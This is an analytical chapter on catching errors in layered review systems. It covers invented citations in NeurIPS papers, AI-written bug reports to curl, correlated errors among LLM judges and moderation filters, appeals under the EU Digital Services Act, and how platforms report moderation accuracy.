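Reviewers can miss invented references, even though anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers and listed 100 references that they had confirmed as invented. These references appeared in 53 papers (the same page also gives the number as 51), about 1.1% of those scanned, and at least three reviewers had read each paper.

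Some of the references should have been easy to spot, because they listed authors such as "John Smith and Jane Doe" and even "Firstname Lastname". Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 by type in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, working alone from GPTZero's data, and classed 66 as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four had a working link or identifier that led to a different real paper, which could reassure a reviewer who clicked but didn't compare the titles.

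Invented references are also rare. If the scanned papers had 50 references each, the 100 invented ones listed would be about one reference in 2,400. A reviewer who checked every reference would find nothing wrong in most papers and would have less time for the argument and experiments. "Firstname Lastname" most likely got through because nobody read the reference list closely.

NeurIPS told its reviewers to flag hallucinations in 2025, according to a board statement quoted in Goldman's (2026) *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The instruction evidently wasn't enough. The board also said that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author might have asked a language model only to format a citation. That is a fair point about the papers' findings, but readers still can't look up a source that doesn't exist.

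The accepted papers alone aren't enough to calculate the reviewers' miss rate, because nobody knows how many invented references reviewers caught in the papers they rejected. GPTZero also sells the tool that found the invented references, so it has an interest in the result.

A separate audit suggests that the problem is larger. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report that about one in 20 NeurIPS papers from 2025, or some 265 papers, contains at least two references that are probably invented. That is about five times GPTZero's count, but their count includes likely cases, while GPTZero listed only the ones it had confirmed and said it had found hundreds. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) also found about 300 affected papers at language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, with a sharp rise in 2025.

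### curl and the flood of bug reports

The curl maintainers review vulnerability reports that other people submit, and AI has made those reports much easier to write. Until 2026 the project paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, somewhat more than 15% of reports used to be real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. At that rate the maintainers had to investigate more than 20 reports to find one vulnerability, and disproving a made-up report that sounded plausible could take a long time.

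The project first tried to discourage bad reports. LWN, a news site covering free software, describes a form that asked reporters to declare any use of AI. The form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Bans failed because people opened new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards and moved its reporting to another site, and the number of reports soon dropped substantially.

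Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that after curl returned to its original reporting site in March, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were real. Nearly all the reporters were using AI, but they had mostly stopped submitting invented vulnerabilities. This improvement increased the maintainers' workload because each real report needs a patch and a public advisory. In 2025, fewer than five of every 100 reports were real. At twice the volume and a rate of 15.5%, 31 of every 200 are real, which is more than six times as many in the same period. In April, Stenberg expected close to 50 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year, but there were already 81 by November.

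Most of the reports were minor, but the project couldn't safely ignore them. According to Stenberg (2026), the maintainers brought a release forward in October 2026 because of one report of a high-severity flaw, the first at that level since 2023. The release also fixed 21 less severe vulnerabilities. This is the rare-target problem again, in a queue where many of the other items are real but unimportant.

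### How well the remedies work

**Planted test items** are known bad outputs that an operator mixes into the review queue so that reviewers find something more often. Raising the share of bad items from 0.1% to 10% takes about 110 planted items for every 1,000 real ones, which gives reviewers 11% more to read. Raising it to 50% almost doubles the reading.

Efforts to help people detect rare targets have shown modest measured benefits. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including slower responses and extra targets that appeared often. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one worked: inserting bursts of trials with many targets and giving people feedback on their performance. It also raised false alarms, which would be expected if it made people readier to report a target but no better at recognizing one. A moderation team could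 copy this method with a short practice session before each spot check, but the gain may not carry over to text.

Changing incentives may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. In another experiment, false feedback reduced misses, but misleading reviewers is not a realistic policy for an employer.

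**A second reviewer** can help a lot if the two work independently. If each misses 30% of the bad outputs and either can flag one, together they miss 9%. If each wrongly flags 2% of acceptable outputs, together they flag almost 4%, and the labour cost doubles. The gain is much smaller if both miss the same subtle errors. In one of Wolfe's seven unsuccessful or partly successful attempts, two people searched together, which didn't improve detection. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases raised sensitivity, the medical term for recall, no more than a second reader did. At NeurIPS, even three or more reviewers let obvious fabrications through, probably because they all skipped the same check.

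In **a blind first judgment**, the reviewer records a verdict before seeing the software's. The software can't influence that first verdict, although the reviewer may still change it after seeing the software's. The reviewer also starts without any useful help from the software, such as the highlighting in Google's pilot. Neither that pilot nor He's study tested a blind first judgment. An operator could test it by hiding the software's verdict on a random half of the items, then comparing reviewers' accuracy between the two halves on items the software got wrong.

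Breaks are appealing if wandering attention causes many of the misses. Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the curl project would take an unusually long one, refusing all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Afterwards he wrote that the maintainers had felt relief within days and had returned to work they enjoyed. He knew of no serious incident caused by the pause, but cautioned that it was too early to be sure. Nobody measured whether the maintainers judged reports more accurately in August, so the pause is evidence about morale but not about misses. The pause also didn't stop other people's AI tools, and Stenberg expected reports to have accumulated. A chatbot company couldn't stop reviewing for a month without also shutting down the chatbot, but it can give individual reviewers shorter sessions.

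**Limits on submissions** reduce the number of reports to review. Reports fell clearly after curl ended its rewards, but the drop lasted only weeks, and curl changed its reporting site at the same time, which may have caused part of it. The later reports came in even though curl offered no reward. Removing payment discourages people who want money, but people who want to help or build a reputation still have reason to submit. Stenberg rejected an entry fee because international payments are a burden and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

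Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that volunteers can help assess them. The maintainers expect this to spread the work among more people, but not to reduce the work per report. Attackers can also learn of these flaws earlier, which the project accepts because the flaws are minor.

Tools that check a single fact have the best-documented results in these cases. Russinovich and colleagues' software looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it can't find. One scan of a whole conference cost about four cents a paper. At that rate, checking all 21,575 NeurIPS submissions would cost about $860. A conference can then act on the results. The ACL, the main language technology research association, published a statement on rejecting papers with invented references, and later decided that the affected papers must go through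 the normal resubmission process.

Human confirmation remains necessary because invented references are rare. GPTZero claims its tool is more than 99% accurate. If that meant a 1% false alarm rate, and papers averaged 50 references, the tool would wrongly flag about 2,400 real references in the NeurIPS scan, far more than the 100 invented ones GPTZero confirmed. Even so, people would have about 2,500 references to look up instead of 242,000, and each lookup has a definite answer.

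A reference checker can't tell whether a real paper supports the claim that cites it. Similarly, curl's maintainers can run a demonstration of a bug to see whether the bug is real, but they still have to judge whether it is a security risk. AI tools now often supply these demonstrations, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce.

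## Combining the layers and adding appeals

A service with several imperfect checks has to decide what to do when one check flags a reply and another passes it. Delivering such replies lets more acceptable ones through, while blocking them stops more bad ones.

### Funnels, parallel checks and votes

In a funnel, such as the invented service uses, each check after the first receives only the outputs the previous one flagged, and the service blocks an output only if every check flags it. In parallel checking, any single check can block an output. OpenAI's image generator partly follows this design, because one classifier can block the request and another can block the finished picture.

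Suppose two checks each miss 20% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 5% of acceptable ones, and their mistakes are independent. A funnel blocks a bad output only if both checks catch it, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so 36% get through. With parallel checking, a bad output gets through only if both checks miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But the funnel wrongly blocks only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of acceptable outputs, while parallel checking wrongly blocks 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%.

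An operator with three such checks could also block only the outputs that at least two of them flag. The table applies each design to the invented service's 100 million daily outputs.

| Design | Bad outputs missed a day | Acceptable outputs blocked a day |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 20,000 | 5 million |
| Funnel of two | 36,000 | 250,000 |
| Two in parallel | 4,000 | 9.7 million |
| Two votes out of three | 10,400 | 720,000 |

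The vote does better than a single check in both columns, an advantage of independent majorities that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

Parallel checks and votes cost more than a funnel because each check has to read all or nearly all of the traffic. At the prices used earlier, running GPT-6 Luna on everything costs about $25,000 a day, compared with about $1,300 for a funnel. No operator could have people review all 100 million outputs alongside the software. Parallel checking therefore suits cheap software, while people nearly always review only the small share of outputs that a funnel's earlier stages send them.

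One poor check can weaken either design, because a funnel misses at least as many harmful outputs as the layer that misses the most, and parallel checks raise at least as many false alarms as the check that raises the most. *Safety-Flag* found two small open models that fail in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Together, they would miss at least 54% of harmful items in a funnel and block at least 85% of harmless items in parallel.

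### Shared blind spots

The calculations so far assume that one check's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. That is unlikely for subtle errors such as the wrong dose in the leaflet.

Suppose a tenth of the bad outputs are of this kind and each check misses 95% of them. If each check still misses 20% of bad outputs overall, it must miss about 11.7% of the other nine tenths. The share that both checks miss is then

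0.1 × 0.95² + 0.9 × 0.117² ≈ 10%

Parallel checking now misses about 10% of bad outputs instead of 4%. The funnel misses about 30% instead of 36%, because the two checks also catch more of the same outputs. In the invented service, about 10,250 bad outputs a day would get past both parallel checks, about 9,000 of them because of the blind spot. Adding a third parallel check with the same blind spot would only lower the miss rate to about 9%, whereas three independent checks would miss 0.8%. A developer who tested each check separately would measure a 20% miss rate both times and see no sign of the shared blind spot.

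Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two checks err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each check misses a share m of bad outputs, then

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

The blind spot in the example gives a correlation of 0.39. The same formula applies to false alarms, where overlap raises the funnel's error rate. If each check has a false alarm rate of 5% and the correlation is 0.39, the two-check funnel wrongly blocks 2.1% of acceptable outputs, or about 2.1 million a day. If the checks were independent, it would wrongly block 0.25%, or 250,000 a day.

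### How often language models make the same errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models, even from different companies.

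A filter gives only two answers, so two filters that both err on an item always give the same wrong answer. The important measure is therefore how often both err on the same item, and studies of models as judges measure this more directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, taking the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, the same as in the blind-spot example.

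Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, so the other eight models added almost no accuracy. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that most of the 100 people did not choose.

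Newer and more accurate models share more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from a general test, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. On 300 pairs from a dataset built for safety training, the correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the three models' average of 71%.

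Using models from different companies didn't lower the correlation much. On the general test, leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as three Gemini models had with each other. Leading models paired with small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. The table shows what these correlations would mean for two checks that each miss 20% of bad outputs.

| Two checks with the correlation of | Correlation | Missed in parallel | Missed in a funnel |
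|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 0 | 4% | 36% |
| A leading and a small open model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 5% | 35% |
| An average pair of the nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, general test (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 13% | 27% |
| The same three models, safety data (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.60 | 14% | 26% |

These percentages are only a guide because the correlations come from comparing answers or sentences, not from moderating live traffic, and they combine misses with false alarms. The small open models were also right only about two thirds of the time, so they would add many mistakes. On the general test, a panel that mixed strong and weak models had more effective votes than the three leading models but was less accurate (91.5% compared with 93.3%). On the safety data, the mixed panel was more accurate.

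Models also share errors on factual questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Some of the correct minority answers were probably lucky guesses, but they suggest that an operator could make better use of the extra models by treating any disagreement as a reason to look up the law, rather than by taking a majority vote. The drawback is that 15 models will disagree on many questions that the best one answered correctly.

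Changing how the votes are counted doesn't solve the problem. Kohli found a gap between the panel and nine independent judges, and established methods of weighting the judges closed at most 11% of it. Hossain and colleagues tried rules that discount votes from judges with shared errors, but on eight fact-checking datasets none beat a plain majority.

### Finding checks that fail differently

Filters can all miss the same kind of harm because none of their makers wrote a rule for it. *YouthSafe* (2025) tested moderation tools including OpenAI Moderation, Perspective and Llama Guard on risks to young people, and found several categories in which all of them consistently missed unsafe interactions. The study presents a competing model and uses categories that the existing tools were not designed around. Even so, a service for teenagers that ran all of these tools in parallel would still have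 missed unsafe interactions in those categories.

Filters can also disagree because their rules differ. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement between filters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard, about half the score those two had with each other. Llama Guard's categories give heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property, while politically sensitive topics were among Qwen3Guard's most common flags. Running Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard in parallel would cover more kinds of content, but it would not necessarily provide a second check on each kind, and it would block content that only one of the two policies forbids.

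In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models fail together. They compressed answers from pairs of models with ordinary compression software, which saves more space when two texts share patterns. Across 38 models, the pairs whose writing had least in common showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Similarity in meaning predicted almost nothing by itself. The effect is modest, and an operator with a few hundred labelled bad outputs can do better by running both candidate filters on them and counting how many both miss.

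People may complement a model better than another model would. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula for effective votes, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. An operator would need the correlation between a person and a model, which neither figure measures. Reviewers who defer to the software's verdict also make their errors more like the software's.

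### The last step of the running example

The invented service filters its output through a funnel of three layers. Suppose it has enough human reviewers to read every item the LLM reviewer flags, and that they catch 80% of the bad outputs they see and wrongly confirm the flag on 5% of the acceptable ones.

| After this layer | Bad outputs still flagged | Acceptable outputs still flagged | Precision | Bad outputs let through so far |
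|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 95,000 | 999,000 | 8.7% | 5,000 |
| LLM reviewer | 90,250 | 49,950 | 64% | 9,750 |
| Human reviewers | 72,200 | About 2,500 | 97% | 27,800 |

The service removes 72,200 bad outputs a day and about 2,500 acceptable ones. About one removal in 30 is a mistake, and one acceptable output in 40,000 is wrongly blocked. But 27,800 bad outputs a day, more than a quarter of the total, reach users. These are the combined misses of all the layers, none of which misses more than a fifth of the bad outputs it reads.

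Human reviewers account for 18,050 of the misses, nearly two thirds. They also release about 47,450 acceptable outputs that the service would otherwise have blocked, or 2.6 for each bad output they release. The LLM reviewer releases about 200 acceptable outputs for each bad one. On these figures, if a miss does more than 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm, the service would do better to block everything the LLM reviewer flags, without human confirmation. If human reviewers caught 95% of the bad outputs, they would release about ten acceptable outputs for each bad one, and the threshold would rise from 2.6 to about ten. Human confirmation therefore makes more sense for satire or rudeness than for weapon instructions, where a miss can do much more harm.

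The service could also use parallel checking within the human layer, with a second person reading only the outputs that the first person wants to release. Either person could keep an output blocked. This adds about 65,500 readings a day, or 47%. If the two people err independently, total misses fall from 27,800 to about 13,400, but wrongful removals rise from 2,500 to about 4,900. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, total misses fall only to about 19,000.

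### Appeals as the last layer

An appeal adds another check after the service has acted. If a user contests a removal, the content stays down only if the new reviewer agrees, so the appeal extends the funnel. This reduces false alarms but may restore some bad content. If someone contests a decision to leave content up, the appeal works more like a parallel check, because another reviewer can remove what the first one passed.

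The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to accept both kinds. Article 20 covers complaints to the platform itself. Its text, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's page *Art. 20 DSA*, requires that complaints be free and electronic and that the system stay open for at least six months after a decision. People who posted or reported the content can use the system.

The law also bars platforms from deciding these complaints "solely on the basis of automated means" and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. According to an article on Verfassungsblog (2024), this wording may let staff supervise the process without examining every complaint. A platform that relied on that reading could send a complaint back to a model much like the one that made the original decision. The two models' errors would be highly correlated, so the second review would correct few of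 the first model's mistakes.

Internal complaints change many decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the service is usually free or cheap for users, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* explains that users don't have to complain to the platform first. Small and micro enterprises are exempt from the duty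 to cooperate.

One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, which the Irish regulator certified in 2024. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them eligible, and made over 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 72% of those decisions, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. It reviewed content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them.

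| Kind of dispute | Decisions after reviewing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

### Why 59% is not an error rate

The 59% covers only disputed decisions, and people are more likely to dispute a decision they believe is wrong. This can greatly raise the share of decisions overturned. In the invented service, about 3.3% of removals are mistakes. Suppose one in ten users appeals after a wrongful removal, but only one in 400 after a justified one. The service then receives about 250 valid appeals and 180 invalid ones, and an appeal body that never errs would overturn 58% of the disputed removals.

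Organisations that campaign against hate speech brought a large part of the centre's caseload. Three of them brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which it reviewed content, and it overturned the platform in 68% of those. Some groups were collecting cases to document a problem. About half of the reviewed cases concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up, so the 59% describes that kind of dispute much better than it describes moderation in general.

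The missing content also skews which cases get reviewed. Suspended accounts made up 44% of eligible disputes but at most 5% of the cases the centre could review, because platforms rarely sent the relevant post. If content has been left up, the centre can often open the link itself. Nobody knows how it would have decided the 7,378 default cases. Counting them with the reviewed cases would give users a win rate of 88%, but most of those wins are not evidence of whether the platform was right.

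The same problem affects User Rights, a German dispute body. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. But among content restriction cases in which the platform should have supplied the material, it decided 66% without full information, nearly all in the user's favour. Where it carried out a substantive legal review, it found 72.1% of decisions unjustified. Two of the authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation tools, so they have an interest in showing that outside review is useful.

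News coverage can make these figures sound broader than they are. Davies wrote in the Euronews article *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* that platforms are "systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech policies", and that TikTok fared worst. The centre overturned TikTok's decisions in 83% of the hate speech cases it reviewed, and YouTube's in 58%. That difference could mean that TikTok's moderation was worse, or that campaigners brought clearer cases against it.

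The decisions are still good evidence about individual mistakes, and similar cases can reveal a recurring one. For example, a Slovak group, digiQ, submitted mostly Slovak-language hate speech that platforms had left up, and the centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the cases it reviewed. A platform could use those posts to test its Slovak filter, but they wouldn't show how much hate speech the filter catches.

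An appeal also corrects an error only if the platform acts on it. After more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign groups, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights found TikTok handled content in line with its recommendations in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms in about 13%. Sometimes opening a dispute is enough, as in the 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases where the platform reversed its decision before the body had to rule.

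### Why appeals reveal few misses in private AI output

AI output can reach this system once somebody posts it. In March 2026, a media development charity disputed a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. Appeals Centre Europe ruled that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April.

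The Digital Services Act fits private chatbot replies poorly. Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, explains that most of the Act's duties fall on "public-facing" online platforms and that it defines content moderation as dealing with material that users provide. A chatbot's reply comes from the service's own model and goes to one person. A regulator might treat a chatbot with public sharing features differently, but a right to appeal would still have an effect only if somebody used it.

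Most of the misses that the centre identified came to light because a third person saw a public post and objected. No third person sees a private conversation, and the user seldom has reason to complain. Someone else may eventually be harmed, but the woman who receives "Your new front door looks lovely" sees only the message. She may go to the police or to the service that delivered it, since she can't tell that a chatbot wrote it, let alone which one.

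A developer could let anyone submit a harmful text, then search its own records for the conversation that produced it. That would require keeping users' private conversations, and the search could fail if the user had reworded the text. This method would also find only misses that had already hurt or alarmed somebody. To learn about the rest of the 27,800 misses, the developer has to check outputs nobody has complained about, for example by relabelling a random sample.

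## Measuring whether the system works

Most moderation figures that platforms publish describe content they removed, so they would leave out the 27,800 bad outputs that get past the invented service's three layers each day. The service's precision would still be 97% if it missed ten times as many.

### One set of mistakes, two error rates

People posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of all items, and removed less than 0.1% of all items by mistake. It also reported that about one in ten removals was a mistake.

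Both error rates count the same mistakes. The 0.1% is a share of everything people posted, and the one in ten is a share of removals:

mistakes / all content = (mistakes / removals) × (removals / all content)

If Meta removes 1% of content and 10% of those removals are wrong, it wrongly removes 0.1% of all content. The 10% figure is more useful for judging Meta's decisions, because the 0.1% would fall if people posted more harmless content, even if Meta's removals were no more accurate.

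Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total. If people posted 200 billion items in that time, the mistakes affected about 0.03% of them, well below Meta's limit of 0.1%.

In its previous quarterly report, Meta had instead claimed that it cut its mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. A company could do that by removing 75% less content, without judging content any better. Precision doesn't have this flaw, because it stays the same when correct and mistaken removals fall by the same percentage.

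A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. If a bug doubled false positives for two days, the quarter's total would rise by only about 2%.

### Why precision and early detection don't give recall

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Instagram's precision had been just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025, so the share of its removals that were wrong fell from nearly 13% to about 8%.

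Neither figure is evidence of what share of bad content Meta finds. Suppose a platform removes 10 million items with 91% precision, so 9.1 million of them are bad. Its recall is 91% if people posted 10 million bad items, but only 10% if they posted 91 million.

Platforms also publish a "proactive rate", which the hateful conduct section of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines as the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. ITWeb reports that TikTok's equivalent figure for South Africa in the last quarter of 2025 was 99.9% of 1.13 million removed videos. If software removes 999 videos and a user's report leads to one more removal, the rate is 99.9%, however many bad videos stay up. A private chatbot whose users never report anything would score 100% even if its filter caught only one bad reply.

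Prevalence comes closer to measuring misses. Meta estimates it by labelling a sample of what people view, so it covers bad content that the filters left up. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. A filter with constant recall lets more bad content through when people post more of it. To calculate recall from prevalence, Meta would also need to know how many views the removed content would have received, which it can't observe.

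### How Meta labels its samples

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company estimates the precision of its enforcement. Meta samples content it has acted on, and people label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break a tie. Estimated precision is the share of items labeled as violating, which Meta reports as a range with 95% confidence. The measure covers most, but not all, of Meta's enforcement actions.

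Meta's example of precision contains a misprint that reverses its meaning. Meta writes that with a precision of 98% to 99%, 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items "were incorrectly identified as violating". The word should be "correctly", as it is when Meta repeats the example later.

A simple random sample needs only about 2,300 labelled items to give a range that narrow. The tiebreaker corrects some labelling mistakes, but not those that the labellers share.

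*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), warns that a confidence range accounts only for random sampling error. If the filter and the auditors misread the policy in the same way, the estimated precision will be too high, and the range will not reflect that error.

Meta's reports show how much labelling can affect measured prevalence. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and violent content rose on Facebook and Instagram, and that of bullying rose on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better reviewer training and workflow changes, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. In the next quarter, the figure for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta wrote that it "appeared to increase" for the same reason.

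Measured from the middle of each range, the Instagram figure rose by about half, or 0.035 percentage points. Labellers had to change their verdict on only three or four of every 10,000 sampled views to produce that rise. The fall in nudity on Facebook that Meta credits to language models was slightly smaller, at 0.03 points. In March 2026, Meta had also announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring prevalence, so some of that fall may come from a change in labelling too. A company can check for this by having its new labellers, human or AI, relabel an old sample.

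### TikTok's automation figures

TikTok reported about 112 million removals to the European Union for the second half of 2025. According to Social Media Today's (2026) account of the report, automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". If the 93.8% applies to the 112 million removals, software made about 105 million of them, and about 2.5 million of those were wrong.

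Six months earlier, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) had reported 27.8 million removals and an "accuracy rate" of 99.2%. The two reports don't show whether TikTok got better or worse, because their figures cover different things. The newer removal total is about four times as large, but it includes advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026). The newer error rate is three times as high, at 2.4% rather than 0.8%, but it covers only automated decisions, whereas the older one described TikTok's moderation systems in general.

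The 93.8% isn't a measure of quality either. The share of removals that software makes depends heavily on what a platform removes, as Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows for ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025:

| Kind of violation | Removals | Share removed by automation |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
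| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All removals | 23.8 million | 81% |
| All removals except spam | 12.9 million | 66% |

A wave of spam would raise Facebook's overall share even if software handled none of the harder cases any better.

What the 97.6% means depends on how TikTok confirmed its decisions. If people reviewed a random sample again, the figure estimates precision, as Meta's does. If TikTok counted every decision as correct unless an appeal reversed it, most mistakes would count as correct, because many people never appeal.

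TikTok's worldwide figures are a reason to ask which method it used. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and later reinstated 8.4 million of them, or 4.8%. Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of reversals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals if both are counted from the same set of removals and the second reviewer applied the same rules to the same evidence. If TikTok's reinstatements meet those conditions, at least 4.8% of its removals were wrong, twice the error rate in its EU report. Both figures could still be right, because the 4.8% covers videos worldwide and the EU rate covers automated decisions on many kinds of content in Europe.

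### Accuracy reports under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. The first reports on a common template came out in February 2026 and another round followed in August, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that the volume of moderation decisions has become easy to compare across platforms.

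The accuracy figures are much harder to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first round of reports from eight platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven, though another passage in the study says LinkedIn's figures are by country. Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country. A figure for Belgium mixes content in Dutch, French and German, so it can't show whether a filter works worse in one of them. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of its content.

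The overall figures are therefore the only ones that all eight platforms supplied. The first three columns of numbers below come from the platforms. The last column is an estimate of the share of bad items among the decisions each platform used to calculate its figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of bad items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
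| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | No possible value |

The estimate takes accuracy to mean the share of all decisions that are right. Every wrong decision is then either a miss or a false alarm. For each bad item in the set there are (1 − recall) misses and recall × (1 − precision) / precision false alarms, so

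share of bad items = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

Facebook's figures fit ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is acceptable, while TikTok's figures fit a collection that is almost entirely bad, such as content it had already removed. TikTok's accuracy would be about 99.9% instead of 91.8% if it had the same precision and recall on traffic that was 1% bad. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same set of decisions, because a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95 imply an accuracy of at least 0.89. They may be averages of separate results, or Snapchat may define accuracy differently.

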